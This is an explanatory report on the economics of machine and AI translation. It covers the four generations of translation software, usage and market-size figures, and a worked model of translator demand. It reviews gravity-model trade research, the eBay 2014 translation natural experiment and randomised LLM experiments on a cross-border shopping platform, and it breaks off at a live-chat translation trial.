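# The economic effects of AI translation on trade, work and productivity

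## What does machine translation change in an economy?

Machine translation is the use of software to translate text or speech. It is free on almost any phone, companies build it into websites and chatbots, and many professional translators start from its drafts. Economists study it because of the language barrier, which is the money, time or opportunities that buyers, sellers or readers lose because they do not share a language. For example, a German manufacturer pays for a Korean version of a manual, and a shopper in Chile loses time on an English product page or does not buy the product.

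*Bridging language barriers* (OECD, 2023) describes three ways to overcome a language barrier, which are learning the other language, hiring a professional and using a machine. Learning takes years, and people with more education are much more likely to manage it. In the 29 countries with data for 2016, an average of 23% of adults could use only their mother tongue, but the share was 10% among people with a degree and 41% among those with no more than lower secondary schooling. In OECD countries where English is not an official language, about half of online vacancies for managers and professionals called for some English, either explicitly or because the advertisement was written in it. Software that translates at almost no cost changes the value of taking a language course or hiring a translator.

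### Four generations of software

The economic evidence spans about twenty years, and translation software changed so much in that time that older and newer results may be about quite different products.

Rule-based systems came first, in the 1950s. Linguists and programmers wrote the dictionaries and grammar rules by hand, and the computer applied them. *人工智能翻译的“能”与“不能”* (Guangming Daily, 2026) places rule-based systems between simple word lists and statistical systems.

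Statistical machine translation was the dominant method from the mid-2000s until about 2016. Google Translate launched in 2006 using this method. A statistical system uses existing human translations to learn which phrases in one language usually match which phrases in another. It then chooses among the candidate wordings by how often their words and short phrases occur in ordinary writing, which Google counted across trillions of words. Because the system works phrase by phrase, it can easily miss how the parts of a long sentence relate to each other.

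Neural machine translation uses a neural network that learns from examples to translate a whole sentence at once. Google Translate adopted it in 2016 and 2017. The transformer, a network design that Google first used for translation in 2017, later became the basis of ChatGPT.

Large language models (LLMs), which reached the public with ChatGPT in November 2022, can translate among many other tasks. Like the previous generation of translation systems, they are neural networks, but their training is more general. A user can tell an LLM who the reader is, which terms to keep and what tone to use. The language-industry consultancy Nimdzi reports that since OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, LLMs have joined or replaced the older neural systems at the main suppliers, and that Google Translate now runs partly on them. A researcher who studies "the effect of Google Translate" may therefore be studying any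 of three technologies, depending on the year.

### Use in 2026

Google's translation tools handle about a trillion words a month, Colliander (2026) reported in *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, on the Swedish business site Realtid. Google published the figure in April in *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (Yao, 2026). It covers Translate, the search engine, the camera tool Lens, and Circle to Search, a feature of Android phones. Yao also reported more than 1 billion users a month and almost 250 languages. The average is therefore roughly a thousand words per user per month, or a couple of pages.

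Google's figures for 2016 and 2026 do not show whether use of its translation tools is rising or falling. *Ten years of Google Translate* (Turovsky, 2016) reported 500 million users and more than 100 billion words a day. That is about 3 trillion words a month, three times the 2026 volume, from half as many users. Google presumably changed what it counts, but Yao does not explain the difference.

Google's count also excludes its competitors, including chatbots. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorted a sample of consumer messages by topic. David Deming, an economist on the team, wrote in his newsletter Forked Lightning that translation made up 4.5% of messages. He put tutoring at 10.2%, or more than 260 million messages a day, which implies roughly 115 million translation messages a day in mid-2025. ChatGPT has since passed 1 billion users, according to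 OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). OpenAI also launched a separate translation page for more than 50 languages in January 2026 (Slator, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate*, 2026). The trade body ATC (2026) found that almost all British translation firms now use AI, though some rely on it far more than others.

Direct sales of machine translation are small compared with the paid language industry as a whole. Colliander, citing the BBC, puts them at $1.4 billion in 2025, excluding ordinary AI subscriptions. Slides from the European Commission's *Language Technology Landscape Conference 2024* (2024) give a larger estimate, €2–3 billion for 2023, so the boundaries of this market are loose. For the whole language industry, Slator's *Inside the USD 30 Billion Language Solutions and AI Market* estimates that customers spent $30.85 billion in 2025. Nimdzi's estimate, reported in MultiLingual's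 *2026 Nimdzi 100 Report Published and Free to Access* (2026), is $72.6 billion, so the two firms evidently define the industry differently. By Slator's estimate, the industry shrank by 2.7% over the year, with traditional agencies down 5.1% and technology platforms up nearly 20%.

Suppliers' revenue is a poor measure of machine translation's economic effect, because most users pay nothing and any gains they make do not appear in that revenue.

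### Three channels

Machine translation lowers the cost of translation that people already bought. A company that has always translated its contracts and manuals can now do so for less, often by buying post-editing, in which a person corrects a machine's translation instead of translating from scratch. In *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* (Lee, 2023), Arle Lommel, an analyst at the market research firm CSA, put the price of post-editing at about 60% of that of a conventional human translation. Buyers cannot save more than they were already spending, which caps this saving at tens of billions of dollars a year worldwide.

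Second, machine translation is used for text that nobody would have paid to translate. Lee writes that companies and public bodies produce billions of documents a year, and that only a tiny fraction ever appears in a second language. For much of this material the alternative to a mediocre translation is, in Lommel's words, "no translation, and that doesn't benefit anyone." Nimdzi reports that firms now translate large amounts of content that they used to leave untranslated. The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit, has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI assistance. The BBC World Service has started an experimental Polish news site, where a small team adapts AI translations of its global coverage (Tobitt, *Inside the pilot BBC World Service website using AI translation*).

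A rough calculation gives an idea of the proportions. At an assumed human rate of ten US cents a word, Google's trillion words would cost $100 billion a month. That is more than the whole language industry takes in a year, on either estimate. Almost none of those words, then, took work from a translator. For the same reason it would be wrong to value them at ten cents each: the users had the option of paying that price and did not take it. To most of them a translated word is worth something between nothing and the old price. (There are exceptions, since the person who would benefit from a translation is often not the person who decides whether to pay for it.)

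Through the third channel, people start to trade or work across languages. When a seller's product page appears in Spanish, a buyer in Mexico can find it, understand it and buy the product. The translation reduces her search costs, meaning the time and effort she spends finding and understanding a product. An engineer who reads a Japanese patent through a browser tool benefits in the same way, as does a migrant who uses live translation on a phone to get through a job interview. These gains can exceed what was previously spent on translation, because a translation that costs a fraction of a cent can decide a sale worth hundreds of dollars. Economists have therefore looked for the effect in trade data, including data from the online marketplace eBay. However, export figures can overstate the gain to the economy as a whole. If the Mexican buyer would otherwise have bought a similar product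 at home, part of the exporter's gain is a local shop's loss.

### Cheaper translation and the demand for translators

Machine translation has two opposing effects on demand for translators. Demand falls for workers whose tasks a machine takes over (the displacement effect), but demand for labour rises when automation makes output cheaper and customers buy more of it (the productivity effect). *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of theory and evidence, stresses that the outcome depends on how much more customers buy. Some of the extra demand may also arise elsewhere, when people who save on one product spend the money on another.

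Suppose, to use invented numbers, that translators in some market translate 100 million words a year at 10 cents each and earn $10 million. Machine translation then halves the price to 5 cents a word. Suppose also that the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, meaning that customers buy about 1.5% more for each 1% fall in price. These small increases compound as the price halves, so volume grows by a factor of 2 to the power of 1.5, or about 2.83, to 283 million words a year.

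If people handle 40% of those words and machines do the rest alone, human volume is 113 million words, 13% more than before. Measured in words, the productivity effect has outweighed the displacement effect. But translators now receive 5 cents a word, so their total pay is about $5.7 million, 43% less than before. Customers spend 41% more on translation than they did, and the $8.5 million that does not reach translators goes to the sellers of machine output.

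The result depends heavily on the elasticity. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed (the price halves and people handle 40% of the words) and shows each quantity as a multiple of its old level.

| Elasticity of demand | Total volume | Human volume | Translators' total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| 2.5 | 5.66 | 2.26 | 1.13 |

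At an elasticity of 1.5, translators would have to keep about 71% of all words, rather than 40%, for their total pay to hold steady. If machine drafts let them work 1.5 times as fast, translating 113 million words would take three quarters of the hours that 100 million used to take, and each hour would earn three quarters of the old pay. Reports of growing demand for human translation and reports of disappearing work could therefore both be correct about the same market.

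The example compares a settled market before the change with a settled market after it, so it leaves out the transition, when people who lose work may spend a long time unemployed or in jobs that do not fit their skills. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise much of the theory for the same omission. The example also assumes the new rate per word, which in reality depends partly on which portion of the job the machine takes. Specialists' pay can rise if software does the easy sentences and leaves them the hard ones, but pay tends to fall if software lets less skilled people do acceptable work. Lee suspects the second, and compares translators with taxi drivers, whose knowledge of the streets lost its value once every phone gave directions. Finding out what post-editing actually pays requires evidence beyond the example's arithmetic.

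### How researchers identify cause

Translation software spread at the same time as smartphones, online shopping and remote work. If a country's exports grew after 2016, any of these may have caused the growth, and a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show which.

The cleanest remedy is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets the tool. A researcher could toss a coin for each of 200 translators and give the software to those who get heads. Talent, experience and typing speed would be about equal in the two groups, so if one group finished much sooner, the software would be the reason. But researchers can't toss a coin for whole countries, and they tend to choose short, simple tasks. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, looking at generative AI in all kinds of work, found productivity gains of 20–60% in controlled experiments and 15–30% in field experiments. Gains were generally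 lower still in natural experiments, which use a real event, such as a software launch, that reaches some groups and not others. More than 70% of the experimental studies set simple, well-defined tasks. A laboratory result for translators may likewise overstate the productivity gain in an office.

Researchers often analyse a natural experiment by difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. For example, a marketplace might launch English–Spanish translation and, over the following year, see its American sellers' exports grow by 25% to Spanish-speaking countries and by 10% to other countries. The method attributes the difference of 15 percentage points to the launch. This is correct only if both groups of exports would have grown at the same rate without the launch. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether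 the two grew at similar rates in earlier years. Spillovers can also bias the estimate. If sellers shift stock from other buyers to Spanish-speaking ones, the launch reduces exports in the comparison group, and the estimate comes out too high.

Sometimes translation software has no clear launch date, and researchers can only compare places that use it more with places that use it less. These places may differ in other ways. Heavy users may live in cities with more migrants or exporters, for example. Researchers can address this with an instrumental variable, a factor that shifts use of a technology but affects the outcome in no other way. Suppose one phone company installs a translation app on its handsets and its rival does not. If use is 10 percentage points higher where the first company happens to dominate, and exports are 2% higher there, each extra percentage point of use goes with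 0.2% more exports. But the first company may also have a faster network that helps exporters. No statistical test can fully rule out such other effects, so readers have to judge whether the assumption is plausible.

All three methods compare two situations, and the baseline is rarely a world without machine translation. eBay already had a translation tool when it launched a better one in 2014. By 2016 half a billion people had Google Translate, so people without a new product could still paste text into an old one. A study of one product launch therefore measures the improvement over the previous tool, and perhaps the convenience of not having to paste, rather than the full effect of machine translation. Multiplying the result won't give the full effect either, because the step from no translation to a rough one may matter far more to a buyer than the step from rough to good, or it may matter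 less if a rough translation leaves her too unsure to buy.

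## Does better machine translation increase trade between countries?

Countries that share a language trade more with each other than countries that don't. It is hard to tell how much of that extra trade a translation tool could create, because countries with a common language are usually also linked by migration, colonial history and similar laws. The best evidence comes from eBay, which replaced its translation software in 2014 for buyers in some countries but not others. Researchers estimated in their published paper that US sales to the affected countries rose by 10.9%, which was lower than their earlier estimates.

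### Shared languages in the gravity model

The usual tool for comparing trade between pairs of countries is the gravity model, which takes its name from Newton's law of gravitation. Two countries trade more if their economies are large and less if they are far apart. Melitz and Toubal (2012), in *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade*, used a standard version for 195 countries:

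M = (Y₁ × Y₂ ÷ Y_W) × (t × p ÷ P)^(1 − σ)

M is the value of country 1's imports from country 2. Y₁ and Y₂ are the two countries' incomes, and Y_W is world output. The exporter charges a price p, trade costs multiply it by t, and P is the general price level in the importing country. σ measures how readily buyers switch between goods from different countries. It is greater than 1, so the exponent is negative and higher trade costs reduce trade.

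If σ is, say, 8, a 6% fall in t raises imports by about 54% in this model. So a language barrier can keep a product out of a market even if it adds only a little to the buyer's cost.

Researchers cannot directly observe the cost of trade between two countries, so they estimate it from distance and features such as a common border, colonial ties and a common language. In *The language effect in international trade*, Egger and Lassmann (2012) collected 701 estimates from 81 articles and found that a common language raised trade by 44% on average.

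Most of this research only records whether two countries share an official language, which is a crude measure of whether their people can communicate. India and Nigeria both use English officially, although a great many people in each do not speak it. The Netherlands and Sweden share no official language, but a Dutch exporter and a Swedish importer can usually communicate in English. Melitz (2008), in *Language and foreign trade*, therefore distinguished between people's ability to talk to each other directly and their use of translation. Direct communication explained far more of the trade between countries, but translation also contributed separately.

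Melitz and Toubal went further by combining four measures into an index: a common official language, the chance that two people picked at random from the two countries share a native language, the chance that they can understand each other in any language, and the similarity of the native languages' vocabularies. One extra point on a scale of 100 was associated with 1.15% more trade, against about 0.5% for a common official language alone. Over the whole scale, that would multiply trade by about 3.2 rather than 1.6, though few pairs of countries are anywhere near either end. Lohmann (2011) and Molnar (2013) also argued that earlier work had understated the language barrier.

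A common language may increase trade because people understand each other, or because they trust people who seem like themselves. If trust were the main reason, translation software could do little to increase trade. Melitz and Toubal attribute at least two thirds of the effect to ease of communication. Their working paper described translators and interpreters as "extremely important", while the abstract of the 2014 journal version, *Native language, spoken language, translation and trade*, uses the milder word "significant".

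*Talking Trade* (2009), a study of trade between Canadian provinces, also suggests that communication matters. In industries that need to speak with their customers to sell to them, trade was higher between provinces whose people were more likely to know the same language. Comparing provinces within one country removes many of the national differences that complicate comparisons between countries.

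### What gravity estimates leave open

These findings don't show what would happen to trade if people in two countries could suddenly read each other's websites, because countries that share a language tend to have other things in common. Melitz and Toubal controlled for legal systems, religion, colonial ties and wars since 1823, but no study can control for everything that makes a Spanish firm comfortable selling in Argentina. Accounting for the number of people from each country living in the other reduces the estimated language effect by 25% to 38%. Some of those migrants moved because of the language, and some would have helped trade whatever they spoke.

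Trade may also lead to shared languages, since people learn the languages of their customers. If German firms sell a lot to Poland and their staff take Polish lessons as a result, a gravity model will show a link between common languages and trade, even though the trade came first. Melitz and Toubal acknowledge the problem and say that research on the benefits of learning a language would have to go beyond their methods.

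Even a perfect estimate of the common-language effect would not measure the effect of translation software. Two people who grew up speaking Spanish can joke on the phone, read a contract closely and notice when the other side is stalling, while a translated product title only lets a shopper read that title. To measure the software's effect, researchers needed a natural experiment with the software itself.

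### eBay's new translation system

eBay handled more than $14 billion of trade among more than 200 countries in 2014. That year it introduced its own system, eBay Machine Translation, in Russia in January, in Spanish-speaking Latin America in May and in parts of the European Union in July. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, concentrated on US exports to Latin America. Russia came first, but it annexed Crimea shortly after the launch, and the sanctions that followed make its trade figures hard to read.

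The software was a statistical system that learned from eBay's data and from text on the web. It also had handwritten rules to protect numbers and brand names, and language experts corrected some of its output to improve it.

Buyers in Latin America had no local eBay sites, so they used the American one, which already showed them menus and category names in Spanish. The new system did not change those. From May, it translated buyers' searches from Spanish into English so that eBay could match them against American listings. From July, it also translated the titles of those listings into Spanish.

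Microsoft's Bing Translator had done both jobs before. To compare the two systems, eBay took the 500 most frequent search queries and asked three linguists whether each translation was correct, with the majority deciding. They accepted 84.4% of Bing's translations and 91.4% of the new system's, so the share of bad translations fell by nearly half, from 15.6% to 8.6%. For example, Bing had translated "ropa femenina" as "clothes female", while the new system gave "women's clothing", which is what an American seller would write. For titles in Spanish, the published paper's *Online Appendix* (2019) reports a similar improvement, from 82.4% to 90.2%.

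New technology often takes years to show up in economic data, because firms have to retrain people and reorganise before they get much out of it. This setting has the unusual advantage that nobody had to do anything to benefit. Yeager (2018) pointed out in *Has AI Improved Productivity?* that buyers and sellers did not even need to know that the tool existed.

### The 2018 estimates

The working paper uses difference-in-differences, with this equation:

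log(Y_ct) = β × (T_c × Post_t) + XR_ct + η_c + ξ_t + ε_ct

Y_ct is US exports to country c in month t. T_c is 1 for the Spanish-speaking Latin American countries and 0 for the rest, and Post_t is 1 from the launch onwards, so their product is 1 only for exports that the new software could have affected. XR_ct is the exchange rate. The term η_c accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as Canada always buying more than Peru, and ξ_t accounts for anything that affects all countries in a given month, such as Christmas. ε_ct is the variation that the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient of interest, β, measures the extra growth in exports to the affected countries.

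The researchers used two comparison groups. The first was US exports on eBay to all other countries. Spillovers are a risk with this group, because American sellers with limited stock may have shifted it to Latin America. The second was general US exports to the same Latin American countries, mostly outside eBay. Hui, one of the three researchers, estimates that eBay accounts for only 1.38% of US exports in the kinds of goods it sells, too little for a change on eBay to affect the total much.

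| Comparison group | Outcome | Months before and after | β | Exact increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay exports to other countries | Quantity | 6 | 0.175 | 19.1% |
| eBay exports to other countries | Quantity | 12 | 0.209 | 23.2% |
| eBay exports to other countries | Value | 6 | 0.131 | 14.0% |
| eBay exports to other countries | Value | 12 | 0.170 | 18.5% |
| General US exports to the same countries | Value | 6 | 0.118 | 12.5% |
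| General US exports to the same countries | Value | 12 | 0.133 | 14.2% |

The percentages in the last column depend on how β is converted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues read β directly as a percentage, and so report increases of 17.5% to 20.9% in quantity. This is a common approximation, but it gets less accurate as β grows. Because β is a difference in logarithms, the exact change is e^β − 1, where e is about 2.718. A β of 0.175 therefore means an increase of 19.1%. Melitz and Toubal quote Egger and Lassmann's 44% as a coefficient of 0.44, in which case the exact figure is 55%. The percentages below follow the researchers' convention unless the text says otherwise.

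The two comparison groups give similar results for value over six months, 13.1% and 11.8%, and the difference is well within the margin of error. If American sellers had simply been diverting stock from other eBay customers to Latin America, the first result should have been clearly higher than the second.

Quantity grew more than value, so the average item sold for less than before. The researchers suggest that American sellers were competing harder with each other, and conclude that buyers gained more than sellers did. But their results also show that sales of cheap items grew faster than sales of expensive ones, which alone would lower the average price even if no seller had cut a price. Buyers may still have gained more, but the fall in the average price does not establish that.

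### Why the published figure is lower

*Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, published in *Management Science* in 2019, gives the increase in exports as 10.9% in its abstract. The reviewers may have doubted the earlier estimate of 17.5%, but it is still in the online appendix, and the new estimate is the answer to a narrower question.

The published paper mainly compares listings with long titles to listings with short ones. Spanish speakers find long English titles harder to read than short ones, so better translation should help listings with long titles more. MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch* reports the central result, that exports rose by 1.06% for each additional word in the title. The headline figure of 10.9% is this effect multiplied by about 10.3, presumably the number of words in an average title.

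If eBay had advertised heavily in Mexico in the summer of 2014, comparing Mexico with other countries would make the extra sales look like an effect of the translation software. But advertising should help listings with long and short titles about equally, as Greenbaum (2019) explained in *Olin research*, writing for the business school where two of the researchers worked. Comparing the two kinds of listing therefore removes the effect of advertising.

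The 10.9% also leaves out some of the real benefit. It covers only titles, while the 17.5% covers everything from May onwards, including both the search box and the titles. It also excludes any gain that was the same for all listings, such as buyers coming back more often because the whole site had become easier to use.

A regression in the working paper nearly reconciles the two figures. In it, exports grew by 5.4% plus 1.3% for each word in the title, which comes to 18.8% for a title of 10.3 words, close to the 17.5%. The published method in effect keeps the part that depends on words and drops the 5.4%, which could reflect better search, advertising or nothing at all (its standard error is 4.3 points, so the data are quite compatible with zero). The rest of the gap comes from a somewhat smaller effect per word.

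The 10.9% figure is the safer one for claiming that translation caused the growth. It probably understates the effect of the whole upgrade, although buyers switching between products can inflate it. A buyer who can now understand a long, detailed title may choose that coat over one with a short title. The method counts this switch as growth for long titles relative to short ones, even though total exports have not changed.

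The estimate also depends on the method. When the researchers measured revenue instead of quantity, the effect per word was 0.89% in the main version, 0.54% using only the six weeks before and after the change in titles, and 1.29% with further controls for products and markets. At 10.3 words, these effects range from about 6% to 13%. All three estimates are positive and statistically significant, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

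### Which sales grew most

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the software worked by reducing buyers' search costs. They use a small model to derive predictions from this explanation.

A buyer is willing to pay w for an item priced at p, and finding and understanding it in a foreign language takes effort she values at s. She buys if w − p − s is greater than zero. In the model, w is always the same multiple of p, so her surplus, w − p, is larger for expensive items. If the surplus is a quarter of the price, it is $2.50 on a $10 item and $50 on a $200 item. If working out an English listing takes effort she values at $3, she skips the $10 item but buys the $200 one. Good translation reduces that effort enough for her to buy the $10 item too, but doesn't affect whether she buys the $200 one.

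So sales of cheap items should grow more. So should sales of anything that takes many words to describe, and sales to people who find searching hard. The working paper tests all of these against the first six months of data:

| Comparison | Larger growth in quantity | Smaller growth in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Type of product | 18.7% for varied goods such as clothing and antiques | 12.5% for standard goods such as phones and books |
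| Share of standard goods in the category | 17.4% in the quarter of categories with the fewest | 6.3% in the quarter with the most |
| Price | 19.3% below $10 | 13.4% at $200 or more |
| Buyer's experience | 17.6% for less experienced buyers | 11.5% for those who had spent at least $2,500 in a year |

Phones and books have product codes, and a buyer can recognise a particular phone with hardly any English, but has to read about a vintage dress, which has no code. Exports also grew less for items with shorter titles, by 6 to 10 percentage points for titles of fewer than 13 words compared with those of 20 or more.

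These differences are the most persuasive part of the study. An advertising campaign or a strong economy in Colombia might raise exports by 17.5%, but it probably wouldn't favour inexperienced buyers, cheap goods, unusual goods and goods with long titles all at once. Each difference on its own has other possible explanations. For instance, experienced buyers' purchases may have grown less because they were already buying most of what they wanted on eBay.

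The evidence for some of the differences is weaker than the table suggests. Over twelve months rather than six, the gap between varied and standard goods shrinks from 6.2 points to 4.0, and the gap between experienced and inexperienced buyers shrinks from 6.1 to 2.2. Neither twelve-month gap is distinguishable from zero. Experienced buyers may have taken longer to notice the improvement and then caught up. The gap between cheap and expensive goods is more robust.

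### Weak points in the eBay evidence

In the year before the launch, US exports to Latin America and to other countries followed similar trends, as the method requires. For the first four months after it, the monthly estimates of the effect are around 5% and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. They rise to 15% in the fifth month and 28% in the twelfth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the delay to sellers, who did not list more goods for foreign buyers until after the first three months. Title translation also started only in July, two months after search translation.

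The explanation is plausible, but the gap would also keep widening for a year if something else were gradually raising Latin American demand. The monthly figures are also hard to reconcile with the headline figure of 17.5% for the first six months. Over that period they average about 9%, or 10% relative to the six months before the launch.

The 17.5% estimate also seems less precise than stated. Its standard error is 0.7 points, which implies a range of about 16% to 19%, while each monthly estimate has a margin of roughly 9 points either way. The calculation treats 18 Latin American countries as more or less separate pieces of evidence. But they got the software in the same month, speak the same language and mostly lie in the same region, so anything that affected the region affected many of them together. In that sense, the launch is a single observation. The comparison of title lengths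 partly solves this problem, and experiments in which a retailer turns translation on at random for individual products solve it better.

To look for an effect of advertising, the researchers checked whether more people in Latin America had opened eBay accounts and found no significant increase. The check is weak because its margin of error is wide enough to include a rise of a quarter in new accounts.

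They also used Brazil as a comparison, since it is in the same region but speaks Portuguese. Over six months, this gives an increase of 20.3%, close to the main result. Over twelve months, the coefficient is 0.553, an increase of 74%, which should not be attributed to translation software. Brazil was entering a recession at the time, so exports to it are a poor guide to what exports to Mexico or Chile would have been without translation. Brazil also eventually joined the programme. Badeka's *Types of Content at eBay*, an undated company post, lists Brazilian buyers among those who could see translated titles.

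The other launches provide a better check. In July 2014 eBay began translating British and Irish listings for buyers in France, Italy and Spain. Exports to these three countries grew by 13.9% more than exports to other countries over six months, and by 13.6% more over twelve. Linguists' acceptance of the translations had risen by 7.4 points for French and 7.8 for Spanish but less than 2 for Italian, so a somewhat smaller effect than in Latin America makes sense. The effect per title word was also smaller, at 0.8%. Exports to Russia from English-speaking countries grew by 17.1% compared with exports from other countries on eBay, but by a statistically insignificant 5.8% compared with trade outside eBay. The researchers are sceptical of the Russian totals.

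The similar result in Europe makes it much less likely that the Latin American one was a regional accident, but it doesn't address problems that all the launches share. eBay supplied the data and chose where to launch, and at least one of the researchers disclosed a financial relationship that might be relevant. Companies usually launch products where they expect them to do well, so the average effect across all of eBay's markets could have been smaller.

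### Extra exports and extra trade

A rise in US exports on eBay does not necessarily mean that trade between countries has increased. Suppose a shopper in Bogotá buys a jacket from a seller in Ohio because machine translation lets her read the listing. Trade increases if she would otherwise have bought a jacket in Bogotá or none at all. It does not increase if she would otherwise have bought one from a seller in Spain, whose listing she could already read, or from an American company's own website, because Colombia would have imported a jacket either way.

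The study's two comparison groups test whether American sellers neglected other customers, not whether Latin American buyers left other sellers. The study is therefore strong evidence that better translation helps exporters who get it before their competitors do. If every exporter got it at once, some of these gains would cancel out. The gains still have value, since a buyer who switches to a foreign seller presumably prefers what she now gets.

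The increase is also modest relative to a country's total exports. eBay accounted for 1.38% of US exports in its product categories. If its share was about the same in Latin America, the 14.0% increase in value raised exports in those categories by roughly 0.2%. But eBay is only one of the places where a Spanish speaker might encounter a page in English.

### The comparison with distance

The result that journalists repeated most often compares the new software to a reduction in the distance between countries. In the working paper, the software had the same effect on exports as making countries 37.3% closer together. Greenbaum gives 26.1% for the published version, and Brynjolfsson told MIT News that the effect was like "making the world 26 percent smaller".

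The study took its estimate of the effect of distance from *There Goes Gravity* (Lendle, Olarreaga and colleagues, 2016), which compared trade on eBay with ordinary trade among 61 countries. That paper estimates that a 10% cut in distance raises trade revenue on eBay by 3.51%. Dividing the 13.1% increase in export value by 0.351 gives an equivalent cut in distance of 37.3%. The published figure seems to use the smaller revenue effect instead. At 0.89% a word for 10.3 words, that effect is about 9.2%, and dividing it by 0.351 gives 26.1%.

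Simple division is only approximate for changes this large. If 0.351 is the elasticity in a gravity model, the exact reductions in distance are 31% and 23%.

A larger problem is that the comparison makes translation look powerful partly because distance matters much less on eBay than in ordinary trade. Lendle and colleagues found that the effect of distance was 65% smaller on eBay, which implies an elasticity of about 1 in ordinary trade. At that elasticity, the same increases in exports would be equivalent to reducing distance by only 12% or 9%.

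Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate by Hui that removing the administrative and logistical costs of exporting, such as customs forms and international shipping, raised eBay export revenue by 12.3% in 2013. Better Spanish translation had about the same effect, raising the value of exports by 13.1%. The gravity model from earlier makes the size of this gain less surprising. If σ is again 8, the model predicts a gain that large when the cost to the buyer falls by just under 2%.

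### Newer systems and other kinds of trade

All the eBay estimates are for statistical machine translation, and for an upgrade from one decent system to a better one. Neural translation arrived two years later. Greenbaum reports that the researchers expected Google's newer system to have a large effect on trade, which seems a reasonable guess, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from the eBay data. Linguists already accepted 91.4% of the translations of eBay's most common queries, so there was little left to gain on those. There was more room for improvement in rare queries, long product descriptions, messages between buyer and seller, and languages that software still handled badly.

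Other evidence suggests that online marketplaces lower language barriers even without a change in translation software. Lendle and colleagues found that eBay reduced the effect of distance most for countries that speak different languages. In China, Chen and Guo studied a policy that lets consumers import goods on an official list through online retailers. Language differences held back imports much less under this policy than in conventional trade. Their study does not isolate the effect of machine translation, and marketplaces also offer photographs, ratings and refunds. These features may substitute for translation, for example when a photograph shows buyers what they need to know. They may also make translation more valuable, because buyers need to trust a listing as well as understand it.

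The eBay result may not apply to the rest of trade. A marketplace already handles payment, delivery and disputes, so once buyers could understand a listing's title, little else prevented a sale. Brynjolfsson warned MIT News against generalising because "not a lot of other changes had to happen". A manufacturer of industrial pumps who translates her website into Portuguese may get an enquiry from São Paulo, but she then needs someone to negotiate the contract, train the customer's engineers and answer the phone when a pump fails.

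Services differ even more from the eBay case. Consultants and architects rely on long conversations with clients, many of them spoken, and the Canadian evidence suggests that such industries depend most on a common language. Software that translated search queries and titles in 2014 could not help them. They may have the most to gain from systems that translate speech well, because their language barrier was the highest to begin with. But a common language also increases trade through trust and personal ties, which account for up to a third of its effect by Melitz and Toubal's estimate. It is unclear whether clients who hear a consultant through a machine will trust her as much.

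## What does AI translation add to online sales?

An online retailer can test the effect of translation more cleanly than economists can study trade between countries, because it can randomly assign shoppers to different versions of its website. One of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms ran seven randomised experiments with LLMs between September 2023 and June 2024. When an LLM replaced a simpler system for translating shoppers' searches, sales rose by 2.9%. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports the results without naming the platform, which has buyers in more than 100 countries and supports about 20 languages.

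For five of the experiments the researchers had data on individual shoppers or products:

| What the LLM did | What the comparison group got | Share who bought | Spending per buyer | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated and refined search queries | Basic translation | +1.2% | +1.5% | +2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions | Existing descriptions, often short or missing | +1.3% | +0.8% | +2.1% |
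| Answered questions before a purchase | A notice that no service was available | +21.7% | −4.5% | +16.3% |
| Wrote marketing messages for phones | A small stock of messages written by staff | +3.0% | −1.3% | +1.6% |
| Rewrote product titles for Google ads | The sellers' own titles | −2.3% | −2.3% | −4.5% |

The changes in spending per buyer and the sales figures in the last two rows could all be due to chance. The figures for ads are per product rather than per shopper. For the other two experiments, on live chat and chargebacks, the company supplied only its own summary results. It reported that an LLM raised sellers' success rate by 15% in chargeback disputes, where a customer asks her bank to reverse a payment.

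### Searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish

The search experiment comes closest to a test of translation. The platform stores its product information in English, so it translates queries from any other language before looking for matches. The older system translated the words without inferring what the shopper wanted, which is risky when a query is two or three words long. For example, the Polish word "zamek" can mean a castle, a lock or a zip, and a shopper mending a jacket needs the zip.

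LLMs can still mistranslate shopping text. *CSRM-LLM* (2025), a paper on product search in new markets, reports that general-purpose translators, including Google Translate and GPT-4, made errors specific to shopping in over 30% of the query–product pairs they translated.

In May and June 2024 the platform tested its LLM on shoppers who searched in Arabic, Japanese or Polish, for nine days per language. About half of the 1.85 million shoppers got the new system, which translated each query according to its likely intent and rewrote it in clearer English. Those shoppers spent an average of about $2.28 over the nine days, compared with $2.21 for the other group. About 8.9% of them bought something, compared with 8.8% of the other group, or one extra buyer per thousand shoppers.

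The increase in sales could plausibly be anything from about 0.1% to 5.7%. The range is wide despite the large sample because most shoppers spent nothing and a few spent thousands of dollars. Other changes in behaviour support the idea that the search results improved. Shoppers clicked on a 2.0% larger share of the products they saw, and buyers seem to have looked at slightly fewer products before buying. Once shoppers had opened a product's page, they were no more likely to buy than before, which makes sense because the LLM had not changed those pages.

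Sales grew by 6.5% in categories where many different products share the market, but did not grow in categories dominated by a few bestsellers. On eBay, too, varied goods gained more than standard ones. Cheaper goods also gained more on eBay, whereas on this platform sales of more expensive products rose by 3.8% and sales of cheaper ones by 0.9%, though that difference may be due to chance.

The 2.9% is not purely an effect of translation, because the LLM also tidied up the query. English speakers who type vague queries might benefit from that too, but the experiment didn't include any. The platform picked these three languages because its older system had handled them badly, so there was probably less to gain in Spanish or French.

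### Live chat with agents in the Philippines

Customers also contact the platform for help, for instance when they can't settle a dispute with a seller. The platform sends many of these conversations to agents in the Philippines who work in English, because agents who speak the customer's language cost about three times as much. In October 2023 it ran an experiment with about 200,000 customers who did not speak English. A randomly chosen group had their chats with these agents translated live in both directions, while the rest chatted with the same kind of agent in English.

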